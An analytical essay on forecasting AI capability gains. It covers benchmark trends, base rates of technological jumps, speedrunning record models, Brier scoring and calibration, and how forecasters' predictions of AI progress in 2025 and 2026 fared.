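The change can have more than one cause. If OpenAI's models are now good enough to speed up its research, the old rate might not return when the backlog ends. A forecaster who finds the backlog explanation plausible could use the average fall of 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5 as a middle estimate, because that average includes both the years of delay and the catching up.

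Measurement could distort any of these trends. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies. This slower growth is a reason to doubt that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in usefulness. It doesn't show that AECI failed to speed up, since AECI and task length measure different things.

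Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR points out that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though models have begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scores on benchmarks made of competition problems may already be too high to show much further improvement.

### Does a developer's last gain predict its next?

GPT-4.5 made a large gain that the next releases didn't repeat. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at the old rate. But o3, released two months later, had a loss of 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's later models didn't match GPT-4.5's loss until around GPT-5.5. Someone who had extrapolated from GPT-4.5 would have expected the break in the loss trend a year too early.

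The same releases show a different pattern on capability. GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, in order of release, scored 127, 142.5, 137 and 149 on AECI, so the gains were 15.5, −5.5 and 12 points. Each gain would have been a very poor forecast of the next, mostly because the series mixes two kinds of model. Without GPT-4.5, which wasn't a reasoning model, the gains are 15.5 and 6.5. The three Claude Sonnet models, released about four months apart, gained 3 and then 7 points. Using the first gain to forecast the second would have given too high a number for the OpenAI models and too low a number for the Sonnet models.

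Claude Mythos Preview led to a similar reversal. Anthropic had fitted a trend of 13.6 AECI points a year to its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The next release, Opus 4.7, scored lower than Mythos Preview and only 1 point above the line. Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, so its score is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's research had slowed.

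Later releases were much stronger. dprkay finds that Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models were close to the line through the Mythos models. Anthropic may have used Mythos to train smaller models, which helped them catch up after a delay. If so, the large gain did predict more large gains at Anthropic, but not in the next release.

Many charts don't show these reversals because they include only models that set a new record, so every recorded gain is positive. Epoch AI also ran its tests on all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions stayed the same. The speed-up therefore doesn't depend on counting only records, but a forecaster trying to predict the next release should still use a series that includes models that scored below their predecessors.

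Over longer periods, developers' gains look steadier. In nostalgebraist's reading, both OpenAI and Anthropic improved at a roughly constant rate before the breaks in their trends and again afterwards. If that is right, a developer's gain in one year was a good forecast of its gain in the next, except around a break. It was less useful for predicting which developer would gain most, because OpenAI improved fastest after 2024 and Anthropic overtook it after late 2025.

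There doesn't seem to be any systematic study of whether developers with larger gains in one period also have larger gains in the next, and it would be hard to do well. With ten independent developers, a correlation near zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6. Developers also adopt each other's methods, so ten real developers provide less information than ten independent ones. Adding more periods would help, but each extra year makes the data more likely to include a break like the one in 2024, when the developer that sped up had earlier gains that poorly predicted its later ones.

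## How rare large gains are, and how to score a forecast of them

Suppose 5% of systems make a large gain in a given year, and a forecaster knows a warning sign that appears in 80% of those systems and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 will make a large gain, and the sign will appear in 40 of them. It will also appear in 95 of the other 950. So only 40 of the 135 systems with the sign, or about 30%, will make a large gain.

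The 5% is the base rate, the share of systems that make a large gain when the forecaster knows nothing else about them. The sign is eight times as common among large gainers as among the rest, so seeing it multiplies the odds by eight:

$$\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}=\frac{8}{19}$$

Odds of 8 to 19 are a probability of 30%. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Chance of a large gain with the sign | Chance without it |
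|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |

When large gains are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few gains. With a base rate of 5%, if a sign caught every large gain but kept its 10% false-alarm rate, 34% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught only 80% of large gains but gave false alarms for 2% of the systems without one, 68% would be correct. Howe's tests of the alarm for copying were too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 2%.

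### Jumps in the history of technology

To estimate a base rate, a forecaster needs past cases and a definition of a large gain. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the energy released by a given weight of explosive.

They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy of explosives.

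The researchers found 88 jumps of more than 10 years, and 39 of them were of at least 100 years. Only 14 of the 39 were also robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. The figure was 4.9% among the 12 trends with at least one such jump, but it is bound to be higher there because trends without a jump are excluded. Only 2 of the 12 had a second such jump, which is more informative than the 4.9%.

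Even 1.4% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and mostly investigated those that looked promising. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies chosen differently and reports big jumps in 12. Its author guesses that a third of those would prove large and robust. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends that AI Impacts studied, and the author suspects that even 8% is too high.

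The number of large jumps also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than 10 years' expected progress if one extends a linear or exponential trend, but none if one extends a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. Land speed records had no such jumps relative to a single straight line, but four relative to a series of separate lines.

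There was no jump in either of the investigation's two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. But the threshold for a jump, ten years of progress, is very high in a field that moves this fast. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecaster with a lower threshold, such as twice the usual gain, needs a different base rate.

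### Speedrunning and machine-learning records

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for one in a much larger set of records, 1,731 world records from 25 categories of speedrunning. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules, and each combination of game and rules is a category.

Improvements get smaller as records accumulate. If $R_{c,t}$ is the time of the $t$-th record in category $c$, the model is

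$$\ln\ln\frac{R_{c,t}}{R_{c,t+1}}=\alpha_c+\beta_c\ln t+\varepsilon_{c,t}$$

For small improvements, $\ln(R_{c,t}/R_{c,t+1})$ is roughly the fraction by which the time falls. Under the formula, the typical improvement is proportional to $t^{\beta_c}$. With $\beta_c=-1$, the tenth improvement would be about a tenth the size of the first. The constant $\alpha_c$ sets the general size of improvements in the category, and $\varepsilon_{c,t}$ is the random variation in each record.

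The model has random effects because it treats each category's $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ as draws from normal distributions shared by all categories. This again shrinks the estimates, most strongly for categories with few records.

Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of every later improvement. They compared it with a baseline of no improvement and with a weighted average of recent improvements:

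| Forecast | Average error | Error giving more weight to large misses |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.77% | 3.33% |
| Average of recent improvements | 0.68% | 3.32% |
| Random-effects model | 0.59% | 3.20% |

The model reduced the average error by 23% compared with a baseline that predicts no improvement, but reduced a second measure by only 4%. A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and all the methods had trouble forecasting them. So the model was clearly better than the baseline at forecasting ordinary gains but hardly better at forecasting large ones.

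Predicting no improvement is also a weak baseline here, because every test case was a new record and so an improvement by definition. The average of recent improvements is a stronger baseline, and the model's advantage over it on the second measure wasn't statistically significant. Predicting no improvement makes more sense when forecasting what the record will be in eight weeks, since the current record may well still stand. For that forecast, Erdil and Sevilla added a simple model of when records fall and got an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no improvement.

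They then applied the random-effects model to 1,552 record scores on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021, measuring gains in log-odds. For 254 benchmarks, they held back the last gain and forecast it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. This is weaker evidence than the speedrunning result, although the improvement looks bigger, because the benchmarks had fewer than four earlier gains on average, too few for a good comparison with recent gains. The only simple baseline left was no improvement, which had to be wrong every time because every held-back result was a gain. The data also couldn't show whether gains shrink as a power law or exponentially, since the exponential version had a similar error of 10.8%.

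The fitted constants give a rough estimate of how much gains persist on a benchmark. After adjustment for the general decline, lasting differences between benchmarks have a variance of 0.20 in the logarithm of the gain, and chance variation in individual records adds 1.16. Two gains on the same benchmark would then have a correlation of about $0.20/1.36$, or 0.15.

With that much luck, large gains are rare but not extraordinary. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that a gain ten times larger than recent ones comes about once in 50 new records. The model can also give a probability for any other threshold. If the median forecast for the next gain is $g$ and the threshold is $T$, then

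$$P(\text{gain}>T)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(T/g)}{1.08}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.08 is the standard deviation of the luck. With a threshold of 0.9 log-odds, a benchmark with a median forecast of 0.2 has an 8% chance of a large gain, and one with 0.4 has a 23% chance. These are chances per new record, so a forecaster who wants the chance per year must also estimate how often records will fall.

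The benchmark data end before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on a similar scale since. The limited later data suggest that jumps are much more common on single benchmarks than on indices. After o1-mini, the next three reasoning models to set new records on ECI gained 6.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points. The 6.0-point gain took about three months. At a rate of 14 points a year, the expected gain over that time was 3.7 points, so even the largest gain was less than twice the expected one. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%, a gain of 2.7 log-odds.

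### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For $n$ systems it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast chance that system $i$ makes a large gain, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Here are the scores of several forecasts for the 1,000 systems with a 5% base rate:

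| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No change, so no large gains | 0.050 |
| The group average: 5% for every system | 0.0475 |
| Last gain repeated, if gains don't persist | 0.095 |
| A certain large gain wherever the sign appears | 0.105 |
| 30% with the sign, 1.2% without | 0.038 |

The last two forecasts use the same warning sign. Treating every warning as certain to precede a large gain scores worse than never predicting one, but converting the warnings into probabilities beats all three baselines.

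A low Brier score can simply mean that the questions were easy, so it means little without the scores of simple baselines on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) reports a best score of 0.081, achieved by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In the example above, saying "no large gains" a thousand times would get a lower score, 0.050, with no skill.

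Forecasts should also be calibrated, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Giving every system 5% is perfectly calibrated if the base rate is 5%, but useless for choosing between systems. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a lack of information. One common fix, Platt scaling, fits a straight line that converts the log-odds of a forecaster's probabilities into better-calibrated log-odds. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a case in which this improved a Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

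A forecaster should set that line, the threshold and the base rate using earlier data, then score the forecasts only on later outcomes, as in Epoch AI's tests of trend lines. If the forecaster is a language model, the outcomes must also come after its training data, or it may be repeating outcomes from that data.

### How skill can look greater than it is

Suppose a forecaster picks 10 of 20 systems at random. If five systems gain more than a threshold fixed in advance, there is a 15% chance that at least four of them are the forecaster's picks, a lead of three or more over the systems not picked. If the forecaster can choose the threshold after seeing the results, the chance of finding one that gives such a lead is 42%.

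Related tasks can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Suppose somebody forecasts whether each of 60 tasks will make a large gain, when half of them usually do, and gets 40 right. If the tasks were independent, guessing would get at least 40 right less than 1% of the time. But if the tasks came in six groups of ten that always rose or stayed flat together, 40 right would mean only four correct groups out of six, and guessing would do at least that well 34% of the time.

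In *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts prefers to count events rather than jumps, because a single event can cause jumps in any number of similar trends. The 14 large, robust jumps came from only ten events. Erdil and Sevilla's significance test for speedrunning resampled 1,481 forecasts as if they were independent, although they came from 25 categories. Their machine-learning test used one forecast per benchmark, which is better, but their data list the medium and hard versions of one face-detection test as separate benchmarks, and one good face detector could set a record on both.

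### The record of AI forecasters

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament to forecast AI, climate technology and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected far more progress in carbon capture and green hydrogen than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

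Forecasters did much better on AI benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. They forecast the best score that any model would reach by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
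| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. The two benchmarks with the largest forecast gains, OSWorld and Cybench, also gained the most. But if a large gain were defined as more than 40 points, the median forecasts would have included none, although both benchmarks gained more than 45. The survey tested only forecasts of gains across tasks, because it had no questions about which model or developer would improve most.

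FrontierMath was harder to forecast than the table suggests. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before its results came out. People who answered afterwards expected slightly too much. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the two scores come from different tests. o3's 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, on which o3 scored no more than about 19%.

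Some participants also gave 80% intervals. The share that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and averaged 81% over the five benchmarks. That average is close to 80%, but the 684 intervals amount to at most five tests of calibration, because all the intervals for a benchmark were scored against the same outcome and scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

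Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

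Todd gives shrinkage as one reason for his error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the new trend and the old one. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued. A January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon (at 50% success) by the end of 2026 was similarly cautious. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster added only a few more in case progress had sped up. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, the same forecaster raised the estimate to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

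Checking forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how often they are too low. A score can pass its December forecast by August, but a score that is still below the forecast in August may yet reach it by December, so it can't be counted as a forecast that was too high.

Unclear outcomes can affect a forecast's score as much as early ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts of what AI would do by the end of the year, five given about an 80% chance and five about a 20% chance. In August, the author judged that AI had done or probably done three of the first five tasks, including solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. AI had clearly not done four of the second five, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. The other three were unclear or close. If those seven judgements stand, the Brier score could be from 0.04 to 0.22, depending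 on the other three. Giving every task a 50% chance would score 0.25.

Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Todd notes that the scenario showed its authors' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast, so the shortfall overstates the error in their probabilities.
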